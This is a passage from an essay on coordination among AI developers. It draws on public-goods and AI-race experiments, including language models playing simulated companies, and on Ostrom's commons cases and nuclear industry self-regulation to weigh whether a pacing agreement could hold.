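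Communication had a good chance of working in these experiments because the computer reported the group's total after every round and a breach could not stay hidden for long. When experimenters restrict what participants can see of one another, groups that are allowed to talk have more trouble developing rules that work. But people who saw more of what others were doing also depleted the resource faster in the first round. Information about rivals seems to help a group once it has a rule to check, but to make people move faster before then. This fits the difference between the repeated game and Armstrong and colleagues' race.

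### Adding people to the group

Even after these experiments, Ostrom was unsure how much the number of users matters. Her handbook chapter *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* lists group size and differences among the members as the two major remaining theoretical puzzles.

*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reports the largest experiment on the question, with 87 sessions and 1,908 economics students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Each student received 50 tokens in every round, usually for ten rounds. Students earned 1 cent for each token they kept, while each token given to the group paid every member, including the giver, either 0.75 or 0.30 cents. A student therefore always earned the most by keeping every token, although the group earned the most if everyone gave all their tokens.

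Most sessions lasted for weeks and rewarded students with course credit, up to 3 points on their final average. A student who missed a round was automatically recorded as giving nothing.

At the lower return, groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. At the higher return, group size made no discernible difference. The result did not depend on the course credit, since three groups of 40 who played for cash gave even more.

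A possible reason is that large groups have more to gain. At the lower return, full cooperation earns each member an extra 10 cents per round in a group of four, compared with $14.50 in a group of 100. Giving is also less risky in a large group. To break even after giving one token, a student needs the others to give an average of 0.78 tokens each in the group of four, but only 0.02 in the group of 100. Isaac and colleagues concede that this break-even test is an arbitrary standard for whether a contribution has succeeded, and it does not fit all their data.

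Large groups did badly when each contribution was worth very little to each member. When Isaac and colleagues cut the return to 0.03 cents in groups of 40, giving fell substantially over the ten rounds. Larger groups also give less, though the effect is milder, when a fixed benefit is split among more people. A token worth 3 cents in total pays each member 0.75 cents in a group of four and 0.30 cents in a group of ten, and the groups of four consistently gave more. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, had already found that larger groups free-ride more when each member's return falls, but that size alone does not increase free-riding.

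Wang and Zudenkova (2014) try to reconcile such findings using a model in which members are sometimes unable to contribute. In this model, adding people strengthens the incentive to cooperate while the group is relatively small and weakens it once the group is large. Half a dozen developers would presumably count as small, so one more contributor to shared safety research might help.

Cooperation also decayed more slowly when more rounds lay ahead, even among people who had played the game several times. Two groups of ten who played 40 rounds at the lower return started by giving 57.5 percent of their tokens and ended at 6.8 percent. A group that played 60 rounds started at 51 percent and ended at 19.2 percent. Three sessions are limited evidence, but developers who expect the race to end within a couple of years would be in a similar position to players near the last round.

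Market experiments give a much less hopeful picture of group size. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler (2004) had people run competing firms in markets with two, three, four or five sellers. The firms earned most if all of them limited output, but each could gain by producing more. Participants could not talk, so they could only cooperate tacitly. Pairs sometimes managed to limit output. Groups of three produced about as much as expected if each firm pursued only its own profit. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some of their markets were close to perfect competition.

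The two results differ because the payoffs change in different ways as people join. In the experiment by Isaac and colleagues, an extra member leaves everyone's return per token unchanged and brings 50 more tokens that could benefit the whole group. In the market, an extra firm takes a share of the same profit. With straight-line demand and constant costs, a firm that breaks a perfect agreement among $n$ firms earns, for one round,

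$$\frac{(n+1)^2}{4n}$$

times what it earned by complying. That is 12.5 percent more with two firms, 33 percent with three, 56 percent with four and 80 percent with five. Retaliation also becomes clumsier. One of two firms can answer a breach by raising its own output and hurt only the culprit, whereas one of five also hurts three firms that did nothing wrong.

A pacing agreement resembles the market more than the public good, so the market experiment suggests that half a dozen developers would not slow down merely in the hope that the others would follow. Open agreements may work better. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann (2012) let participants who ran competing firms talk to one another, which raised profits whatever the number of firms. Medium-sized groups gained most, because pairs could often collude without talking.

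### A danger line that nobody can locate

In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) studied groups that had to avert a catastrophe together. Each of ten players held 20 chips. Contributing cost a player 10 cents for each of the first ten chips and €1 for each of the other ten. Every contributed chip paid each player 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before contributing, players could propose a target and pledge an amount, but the pledges were not binding.

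When the threshold is known, the game is mostly a coordination problem. If the nine others contribute 15 chips each, the tenth player can pay €6 for 15 chips and avoid the €15 loss. Nobody gains by withholding a chip, because the group would then miss the target. Most groups met the target.

Barrett and Dannenberg then told other groups only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. One more chip now lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. A chip that cost a player €1 returned 20 cents to that player, 15 from the lower risk and 5 as a payment, but was worth €2 to the group as a whole. Players were therefore tempted, as usual, to leave the expensive chips to others, and cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect when the threshold was known.

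Groups can tolerate some uncertainty about the threshold. With these payoffs, contributing an expensive chip pays for itself if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the width of the range in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behavior changed sharply around a dividing line. Groups with ranges narrower than this often avoided the catastrophe, while groups with wider ranges almost never did.

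Nobody knows which level of AI capability is dangerous, so developers' uncertainty about the threshold is probably wide. Each developer can sincerely agree that a catastrophe must not happen and still reason that one more increase in capability is unlikely to cause one. Fudenberg and Koh's firms could pace themselves partly because they knew where the safety threshold was. Research that narrows down where the danger begins may therefore help cooperation more than research on how bad a catastrophe would be.

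Developers could also agree on a limit of their own, such as a score on a test of a model's hacking ability. A clear limit makes breaches easier to recognize, but it does not recreate the incentive in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, where the group automatically suffers a loss if it misses the threshold. A developer that slightly exceeds an agreed test score will usually face no automatic consequence, so the other parties would have to penalize it.

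### Two people in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the race model of Han and colleagues into a two-player game. They recruited paid participants through the online platform Prolific and analyzed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did.

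The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But winners, unlike losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

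The table shows the average total payoff to a player who makes the same choice in every round, and the share of people's choices that were Unsafe from the second round on.

| Cap on the risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

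At a cap of 60 percent, two players who are always safe earn more than twice as much as two who never are, and a player who always races against a safe one would also earn more by staying safe. Yet people chose Unsafe more than half the time. One reason is that a player can win without racing throughout. Choosing Unsafe once against someone who is always safe wins the whole prize by half a step, and in a nine-round race it carries a setback risk of less than 7 percent.

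Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would behave more safely under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, but participants did not. The researchers added the 10 percent cap after seeing the first results. Participants chose Unsafe somewhat more often under that cap, but the difference is barely significant in a direct comparison and not significant in the main regressions. Participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, did not predict their behavior either.

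The other player's previous move was a much better predictor. A rival's Unsafe choice roughly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round. This is conditional cooperation, as in the villages Ostrom studied, but here it mostly spread unsafe choices. Monitoring was perfect, since the players could see each other's every move, but it did not produce restraint among people who could not talk or agree on a rule.

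The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they trailed by. This association was only just significant in one version of the analysis ($p=0.048$) and not significant in another ($p=0.113$). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. Leaders often got ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the comparison does not separate the effect of leading from a tendency to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they found the effect by exploring the data and that it does not establish cause.

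The race also leaves out the danger that a pacing agreement is meant to reduce, because a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, not the rival or anyone outside the game.

### Individuals playing companies

Participants in that race could earn a bonus of at most £5, and most of Isaac and colleagues' students played for a few points of course credit. People can be generous or careless with rewards this small. The sessions played for cash indicate that switching between small rewards makes little difference, but they didn't test how a company would act if waiting meant giving up billions of dollars. Chief executives also reached their positions through years of competition, while the students and online volunteers went through no comparable selection.

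Psychologists led by Chester Insko and John Schopler compared individuals with small groups in the prisoner's dilemma and found that groups usually competed harder, partly because they expected the other group to do the same. If companies behave like those groups, experiments with individuals make cooperation between companies look easier than it is. The face-to-face talk that worked so well in experiments by Ostrom and colleagues may also be less effective when the people who make a promise have to persuade boards, investors and engineers, or when a successor inherits the promise.

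Companies have some advantages over the undergraduates in these experiments. They can hire auditors, write detailed rules and put money at risk as a guarantee. Their employees can also object to a breach or report it, as the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* might, while a lone player has no colleagues who could do so.

Experiments with student volunteers also cannot show what happens when group membership changes, because the experimenter decides who plays and nobody can join halfway through and ignore what the others have agreed.

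### Language models in the same race

Because recruiting people is expensive, researchers have also run these experiments with language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* compares the human results with those of seven models in two-player races. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 percent for Google's three Gemini models. People's behavior also varied widely, while each model's varied fairly little.

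Two OpenAI models then played in groups of three, four and five, in 180 races with 6,120 decisions.

| Players | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as players were added. Position in the race affected only GPT-5-nano, which chose Unsafe in 20 percent of rounds when it led and 33 percent when it was last. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the order reversed, to 63 percent when it led and 50 percent when it was last. Across the models tested this way, changing the description from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than changing the number of rivals did.

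Models may also have trouble following the game. When the researchers questioned one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, about the race, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state correctly only 22 percent of the time. This model did not play in the larger groups, so its errors do not prove that the OpenAI models were confused, but nobody gave those models the same test.

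The experiment would not have isolated the effect of group size even with a model that understood everything, because the payoffs changed with the number of companies. When every company chooses Safe, each earns 1 unit per round in a group of two, a third of a unit in a group of three, and nothing in a group of four, while each loses 0.2 units in a group of five. A rise in Unsafe play could therefore have come from the payoffs alone. Isaac and Walker avoided this problem in 1988 by holding the return to each member constant while they changed the number of people. Nobody has yet done the same for an AI race with human players.

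## Field studies of shared resources

Field studies show what happens when people can lose their livelihoods by managing a resource badly and newcomers can arrive uninvited. Most of the evidence comes from comparing places that are only partly similar, so causes are harder to isolate than in a laboratory.

### Watching the neighbors

Farmers around Valencia, in eastern Spain, have shared the water of the Turia River for centuries, and Ostrom rates their institutions as robust. The irrigated land covers about 16,000 hectares, and over 80 percent of the farms are smaller than one hectare. When water is low, as it usually is, the farms along each canal take it in a fixed order. A farmer may take all he needs on his turn, as long as he wastes none. If he is not there to open his gate, he has to wait for the next round. Farmers therefore work near the canal as their turn approaches, and from there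 they can easily see what the person ahead of them is doing.

Farmers around Valencia pay guards to patrol their irrigation canals. Each canal's guards work for an official whom the farmers elect and who must farm land on that canal. These officials hold a court outside Valencia's cathedral every Thursday and decide disputes on the spot, without lawyers.

Fifteenth-century books of fines survive from Castellón, where farmers had nearly the same system. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had roughly 25 chances a year to take water illegally. The books record about 200 thefts a year, or 0.8 percent of those 25,000 chances. The guards surely missed some, but even four times as many thefts would be only about 3 percent. The fines were a few pennies at most, and the accuser received a third of the money.

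A thousand users is not a small group, but a farmer who took water out of turn usually took it from somebody nearby.

Monitoring took just as little effort in Alanya, on Turkey's south coast, where about 100 fishers had fought over the best spots in the early 1970s. Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade working out a rotation. Each September the fishers draw lots for named spots. Each day, every boat then moves one spot east until January and one spot west until May. A crew due at a good spot arrives early in the morning and would catch anyone who had taken it out of turn. Fishers have settled the few breaches at the coffeehouse. Ostrom nevertheless calls the arrangement fragile, because no rule limits how many people may fish.

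Two other Turkish fisheries, under the same national laws, never developed working rules. Bodrum had about 400 fishers, and the Bay of Izmir had 1,800. In Bodrum, people with small boats competed with trawlers, sport fishermen and charter boats. The government had encouraged some fishers to build trawlers, and their early profits attracted others until the fleet as a whole cost more to run than it earned. The larger groups were also more divided, so we can't tell from this comparison whether size or conflicting interests contributed more to the failure.

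### Pumping limits under Los Angeles

The cases in Ostrom's book most like an agreement among AI developers are the groundwater basins near Los Angeles, because many of the parties were organizations with lawyers and customers. Cities, water companies and industrial firms pumped from the same basins, and California law made it risky for them to hold back. Owners of the land above a basin had the first claim to its water, but a user who openly took more than the surplus for five years could acquire a lasting right to the water. Lawyers therefore told their clients to pump as much as they needed and defend their rights later.

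The Raymond Basin was the smallest, and the city of Pasadena pumped about half of its water. At first the city protected the basin alone, as Olson's argument would predict for such a large user. From 1914 to 1923 it captured floodwater and let it seep into the basin, where its neighbors could pump it too. By the 1930s the city was no longer willing to pay for everyone. It tried to negotiate a voluntary cut in pumping, failed, and in 1937 sued the 31 other producers.

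The court asked a state agency to measure the basin. The agency's draft report, which took until 1943 and cost about $53,000, found that the parties were pumping 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin that could sustain 21,900. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic meters.) The report gave all the parties the same estimate of how much they had to cut.

The lawsuit also meant that if negotiations failed, a judge would decide who had to cut back, whereas before the parties would have kept racing to pump water. In Ostrom's illustration, which uses round numbers, landowners pump 12,000 acre-feet and the other users 18,000, and together they must come down to 22,000. If the judge sides with the landowners, the others are left with 10,000. If he sides with the others, the landowners are left with 4,000. Cutting everyone by the same proportion leaves the landowners with 8,800 and the others with 13,200.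 If both sides thought the judge equally likely to rule either way, they would expect 8,000 and 14,000 on average from a trial. The proportional cut was close to that for both, and it spared them the legal fees and the risk of a terrible result.

Within six months of starting serious talks, 30 of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to cut proportionally. Another signed later, and the judge's ruling of December 1944 bound the one party that never signed.

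Agreement was harder to reach in the West Basin, which had around 500 pumpers and no dominant one, although 19 of them took about 85 percent of the water. Seawater was seeping into wells near the coast, but pumpers farther inland felt safe. Three producers sued in 1945. The official report in 1952 estimated the sustainable amount at 30,000 acre-feet a year, when pumping had already reached 90,000.

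Even supporters of a limit refused to cut pumping by two thirds. A committee of the pumpers' association looked for a cut that would not seriously hurt any producer's finances, and settled on 25 to 30 percent, which left pumping at about twice the sustainable level. To make up the difference, the pumpers helped create a public district in 1959 that taxed pumping and used the money to refill the basin with imported water. AI developers who negotiated a pacing agreement this way would probably slow down only as much as their businesses could bear, even if safety required more. They could also tax themselves to fund safety research, but it would be harder to measure how much of the gap that research had closed.

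The committee also had to choose a base year for each pumper's share. It chose 1949, when the estimated rights came to 63,728 acre-feet, over 1944, when they came to 44,387. This favored producers who had kept increasing their pumping during the case. The California Water Service Company, which had helped start the lawsuit and had kept its pumping steady, lost share to them and refused to sign, though it stayed within its limit. AI developers who divided future computing power according to current use would similarly reward whoever expanded fastest during the talks.

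The agreement bound nobody until the holders of 80 percent of the rights had signed, which assured pumpers that they would not be cutting back alone. It passed that mark in 1954. The city of Hawthorne refused to join and pumped more every year. By 1960 it was taking at least 2,250 acre-feet above its share. This saved the city at least $100,000 over the period, while its neighbors' wells suffered and the signers bought expensive imported water. The association put Hawthorne's mayor on its executive committee, but the city still did not cut back. It complied only after the final judgment of 1961 limited everyone, including those who had not signed, and it had lost its appeal.

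| Basin | Pumpers | Largest users | Lawsuit to final judgment | First cut | Cost of settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond | 32 | Pasadena, about 50% | 1937–1944 | about 25% | about $300,000 |
| West | about 500 | 19 producers, about 85% | 1945–1961 | 25–30% | about $3 million |
| Central | about 750 | no dominant user | 1962–1965 | 20% | about $450,000 |

Central Basin had the most pumpers of the three basins, yet it settled fastest. Its producers were less threatened by seawater, and they had watched two neighboring basins go through the same process. They hired a private engineering firm before going to court, borrowed West Basin's rules, and had an interim agreement within ten months of suing. Experience and a tested formula seem to have mattered more here than the number of parties, though three basins are too few to be sure.

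### What the courts and the monitor added

Under each agreement, the court appointed a watermaster as official monitor. The watermaster checked the meters and published every party's pumping once a year. To stay neutral, it did not prosecute anybody, but any holder of a water right could take an offender to court. When the Moneta Water Company pumped more than its share for a couple of years, the watermaster devoted several pages of its annual report to the company, which soon began to comply. Ostrom counts 107 years of operation across the three basins and calls the level of breaches insignificant.

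In 1985 this monitoring cost $3.00 per acre-foot in the Raymond Basin and $2.40 in the West Basin, or between 1 and 2 percent of the average cost of the water. The users paid two thirds of this cost and could ask the court for a different watermaster. They also had a lot to lose. In the West Basin, water cost about $236 per acre-foot under joint management and would have cost about $739 if imported water had replaced all the groundwater.

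The pumpers designed the cuts, negotiated the shares and paid for most of the monitoring, but the details support Ostrom's view that they needed the courts.

Pasadena had already tried a purely voluntary agreement. The courts then forced the parties to face a worse alternative, bound the holdouts, and stopped newcomers who began pumping without buying rights. Half a dozen AI developers could hire a shared auditor to do the watermaster's job, but they could not give anyone the judge's power over companies that had never agreed.

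Public data also mattered. Many producers in the West Basin had believed that salty wells were a problem only along the coast. In 1944 a study done with the U.S. Geological Survey found no natural barrier to stop seawater from advancing through the whole basin. All the large producers met that December and started work on a joint response.

But courts and experts were not enough to limit pumping in the Mojave Desert, to the northeast. A public agency there hired a lawyer who had worked on the West and Central Basin cases, and in 1966 it sued to settle water rights across a region with 15 groundwater basins. The agency treated them as a single basin and dealt mainly with the largest pumpers. Nobody formed an association in which small and large users could argue out their differences, and officials disagreed about the facts. In 1964 the state's water department had denied that two of the larger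 basins were overdrawn, while the agency called the overdraft along the Mojave River an "unquestionable fact". The agency suspended the lawsuit in 1974, and the region still had no limit on pumping when Ostrom wrote.

### Too many nets at Mawelle

About 300 fishers lived in Mawelle, a village in southern Sri Lanka, when the anthropologist Paul Alexander studied it in the early 1970s. Many of them fished from the beach with nets half a mile long. Each net had eight owners and needed at least eight men to work it. Only two nets could be in the water at once, so the village had a fixed sequence that gave each net its turn in the best places and at the best hours. Alexander saw no dispute over the order in two years, although three men were murdered in the village while he was there.

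The rotation worked, but the limit on the number of nets failed. Ostrom reports Alexander's calculation for a village with 20 nets, where a man with one share receives 1/160 of the catch. If his two sons split that share, each gets 1/320. If one of them instead helps build a new net, each gets 1/168. The family nearly doubles its income, while every other share loses about 5 percent. Each new net was a good investment for the family that built it, even when the village already had more than it needed.

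A 1933 law was supposed to freeze the number of nets, and officials registered 32. Then a new road and an ice factory made it easier to sell fresh fish, and prices rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941. By 1945 the village had 71 nets. Fishers petitioned the government to enforce the limit, and in 1946 an official agreed to cap the number at 77. Fishers added only seven more nets over the next two decades.

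In 1964 a local businessman persuaded his member of parliament to let him add nets, and a rival soon did the same through the opposing party. To exclude the 24 newcomers, the existing owners skipped net 84 after net 83 had taken its turn and started again at net 1, so the turn of net 85 never came. When they tried this again in 1966, the two sides fought at sea, and the police made sure the new nets joined the rotation. By 1971 the village had about 100 nets, when 20 to 30 would have been enough, and the average net went into the water only seven times that year.

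Mawelle had a small community, easy monitoring and a rule for taking turns that nobody broke. Its fishers also understood what was happening to them. But they lacked the power to exclude newcomers, because politicians could override them in exchange for votes. The same could happen in Alanya if fishing there became more attractive. The pumpers near Los Angeles avoided this problem because the government helped them close the group to newcomers.

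### How far the cases can be generalized

Ostrom and her colleagues compiled a bibliography of almost 5,000 studies of shared resources and picked a small number that described the resource, the rules and the results in enough detail. In her book, Ostrom scores 14 cases or groups of cases against the design principles. The six robust cases satisfy every principle that applies to them, while none of the five failures satisfies more than three. The three fragile cases fall in between.

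This is weaker support than it seems, because Ostrom drew the principles from five of the six robust cases, so those five were bound to fit. She also scored the cases herself, knowing how each had turned out. The California basins are a better test. They satisfied two principles during the pumping race and all eight after the settlements. Cases chosen in this way can prove that self-governance is possible and suggest what it needs, but they can't show how often groups that try it succeed, since many failed attempts probably went unrecorded.

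Other researchers have since checked the principles against cases that Ostrom did not choose. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, analyzed 91 studies and found the principles well supported. They also split three of the principles in two, as Resilience Alliance's *Revisiting Ostrom's Design principles for community-based Natural Resource Management* describes. Monitoring, for example, became one principle about watching the users and another about watching the resource. The distinction is useful for AI because an auditor might be able to confirm that every developer followed a rule, but not whether the rule was keeping anyone safe.

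A review of published cases can still reproduce their biases, and it can't easily separate causes from effects. A thriving fishery can afford guards and meetings, so some of the principles may partly result from success.

The principles that matter most also vary with the resource. Jacopo Baggio and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Success and Failure in the Commons*, compared 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Clear limits on who belongs to the group mattered more for resources that move, such as fish, and monitoring mattered more for those that don't, such as forests. Rules that fit local conditions, and benefits in proportion to what each user contributes, were important for all three. The knowledge needed to build advanced AI moves easily between companies and countries, so if the analogy holds, clear limits on membership may matter more than monitoring in a group of AI developers.

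Statistical studies support monitoring too. In *Local Enforcement and Better Forests*, Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom (2005) examined 178 groups of forest users and found that forests were in better condition where users regularly monitored and enforced their rules. Nicolás Gutiérrez, Ray Hilborn and Omar Defeo (2011) studied 130 fisheries that users and governments ran together. They found that strong leadership mattered most to success, ahead of quotas and social cohesion, and that enforcement mattered less. The results are easier to reconcile if a good leader persuades people to comply before anyone has to punish them.

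Users can also outperform a government that replaces their rules with its own. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) compares 97 farmer-owned irrigation systems in Nepal with 21 government-owned ones. Engineers had improved the government's canals with modern concrete works, but without learning how the farmers shared the water. At the far end of these canals, where water runs short first, farmers used their land for the equivalent of 1.8 full growing seasons a year, compared with 2.4 in the farmer-owned systems. The government's systems still did worse after the researchers allowed for differences in size, slope, income and other sources of water.

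### Group size and unequal stakes in forests

Amy Poteete and Ostrom (2004) reviewed research on forests in several countries in *Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action*. They found no simple rule that smaller groups do better. The relationship between group size and cooperation seems to be nonlinear for at least some kinds of cooperation, and it depends on the group's institutions. Success can also affect size, for instance when a well-run forest gives people a reason to stay in the group, so a survey that found thriving large groups would not prove that adding members had helped them.

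Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal (2001) found that among 28 communities in the Indian Himalaya, medium-sized groups were more likely than small or large ones to provide paid guards for their forests. A guard costs about the same however many households share the bill, so a small village may not be able to afford one, while a large village has more trouble collecting the money. Wu Yang and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern in China's Wolong Nature Reserve, where groups of households each watched over a piece of forest. Groups of intermediate size put in the most effort and gained the most forest cover. As groups grew, members were more tempted to leave the work to others, but they could also put more pressure on anyone who did.

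Small groups in the Himalaya had trouble paying for monitoring. Half a dozen AI developers with billions of dollars can easily pay for an auditor, so the argument for a somewhat larger group is much weaker in their case.

Evidence on unequal stakes is just as mixed. George Varughese and Ostrom (2001) compared 18 groups of forest users in Nepal and found that differences in wealth, location and culture did not reliably predict failure. Groups often designed rules to deal with these differences, such as one giving people who lived farther from the forest a different way to take part. Poteete and Ostrom also conclude that institutions can reduce differences between members or compensate for them.

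The basins near Los Angeles suggest that some kinds of inequality help a group cooperate and others hinder it. Pasadena's size helped because a city that pumped half the water had good reason to pay for the lawsuit. In the West Basin, inland pumpers were safe from seawater, so they had less reason than coastal pumpers to cut back. A dominant AI developer might likewise lead an agreement if it expected to bear much of the damage from a catastrophe, but it would have less reason to do so if its dominance made it feel safer.

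### From villages to the planet

Ostrom and colleagues noted in 1999 that rapid growth in the number of users can strain any shared resource. Newcomers often don't know the rules or how the resource works. Existing users then feel threatened and may stop limiting their own use, or even join the race to use it up.

They also gave six reasons why global resources are harder to govern than local ones. Many more people are involved, and their cultures differ, which makes it harder to find common interests. Global systems affect one another in complicated ways. Change is getting faster, so lessons from the past become less useful. Countries join agreements voluntarily, so each can hold out for special treatment. Finally, there is only one planet to experiment on, whereas a village that ruined its pasture could sometimes move, and a region with many fisheries could risk a bad rule in one of them.

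Having only a few frontier developers makes it easier to agree on rules, at least among the companies themselves. It helps much less with the speed of change or with having only one planet on which to try out rules. Alanya's fishers needed over a decade of trial and error, and the West Basin took 16 years to reach a final judgment. Central Basin was quick only because it could learn from its neighbors' mistakes. AI developers would have no neighbor to learn from, and their technology might change several times before they finished negotiating.

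*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* is more optimistic, arguing that small and large shared resources pose the same basic problem, so the principles behind successful cooperation should be similar. In *Design principles for global commons*, Stern (2011) finds that much of Ostrom's list applies to global resources and the risks of emerging technologies, but that it needs changes and additions.

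Ostrom's principle that monitors answer to the users is probably the one that most needs changing for AI. It was good enough for the groundwater basins under Los Angeles, where the pumpers who paid the watermaster would also lose their wells if it did a bad job. If AI developers hired their own monitor, most of the people at risk would have no say in who it was or what it checked.

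## Industries that regulated themselves

Companies in several dangerous industries have paid for their own monitors, and researchers have measured some of the results. These cases resemble AI more than a village fishery does, because the members are companies and most of the people at risk are outsiders.

### One company's accident, everyone's reputation

In 2002 the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued that firms in the same industry share a reputation. Outsiders often can't tell a careful firm from a careless one, so an accident at one firm makes them think worse of all the others. Barnett and King add in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that governments sometimes punish a whole industry because they can't identify the culprits. For example, the US government did not know which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged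 all chemical producers for the cleanup.

Barnett and King studied how 92 chemical industry accidents between 1980 and 2000, each of which injured or killed someone, affected the share prices of other chemical firms over the following five days. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. Afterwards it cost them about 1.1 percent. The loss became negligible after 1989, when the US industry's trade association launched a safety program called Responsible Care.

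Like public tolerance of AI, a shared reputation resembles a common-pool resource, but *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* argues that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" public good, which is only as strong as its worst contributor. Small industries have an advantage with such goods. If each firm has an independent 5 percent chance of a serious accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident is 26 percent with 6 firms and 74 percent with 26.

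On the other hand, firms could share a reputation less when there are few of them. The public can tell half a dozen famous AI companies apart more easily than hundreds of chemical manufacturers, so a developer might even gain customers from a rival's accident. But evidence from the car industry suggests that fame doesn't protect a company from its rivals' mistakes. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman, which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company that issued the recall.

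### The nuclear operators' institute

The most common model for AI self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. That December, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded INPO to inspect one another. Its first chairman explained that an accident at any plant would affect them all: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed study of the institute, takes its title from that remark and describes the surprising success of self-regulation in the industry. Rees also reports that the utilities had operated in isolation before the accident. The crisis therefore helped create their solidarity, and AI developers that are rivals today might also cooperate after a comparable shock.

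The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. It reported that INPO's members were 26 utilities with 104 reactors at 66 sites, and that a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site, where it also watched the operators handle emergencies in a simulator. It then took a week or two to write its report and go over it with INPO's president.

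Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and between 10 and 15 percent got a 3 or a 4. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant that the plant had to shut down, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. One chief executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Other chief executives often offered to lend staff to the poor performer.

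The utilities' mutual insurer could also see the grades, and it charged lower premiums for the best sites. No utility had ever left INPO, but the insurer required any that did to arrange equally strict oversight elsewhere, and the insurer's board would probably have considered canceling that utility's coverage.

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and several letters, but was not satisfied with the owner's response. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, then ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

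The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) used graduated penalties, like the villages Ostrom studied. A weak plant first got a poor grade, advice and an uncomfortable meeting, then higher insurance premiums. As a last step, INPO could report the plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the legal power to close it.

The oil spill commission reports that the nuclear industry greatly reduced automatic emergency shutdowns and cut its rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of its 1980s level. Researchers cannot easily determine how much of this improvement INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and every US plant belonged to INPO, leaving no nonmembers for comparison.

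Competition does not seem to have made American nuclear plants less safe. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that compete in wholesale electricity markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) found that safety did not get worse at these reactors and improved on several measures. The industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission continued to inspect them, so the finding doesn't show how competitors would behave without oversight.

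This oversight did not catch everything, either. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that corrosion had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel. Only about three-eighths of an inch of material was still holding back the coolant, according to Science 2.0's *Fukushima report questions US nuclear safety culture*. The NRC had let the plant run despite strong signs that it was breaking the rules, and INPO's regular inspections had not prevented the problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. The public can't easily judge this because INPO shares its grades only with the industry.

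### Responsible Care

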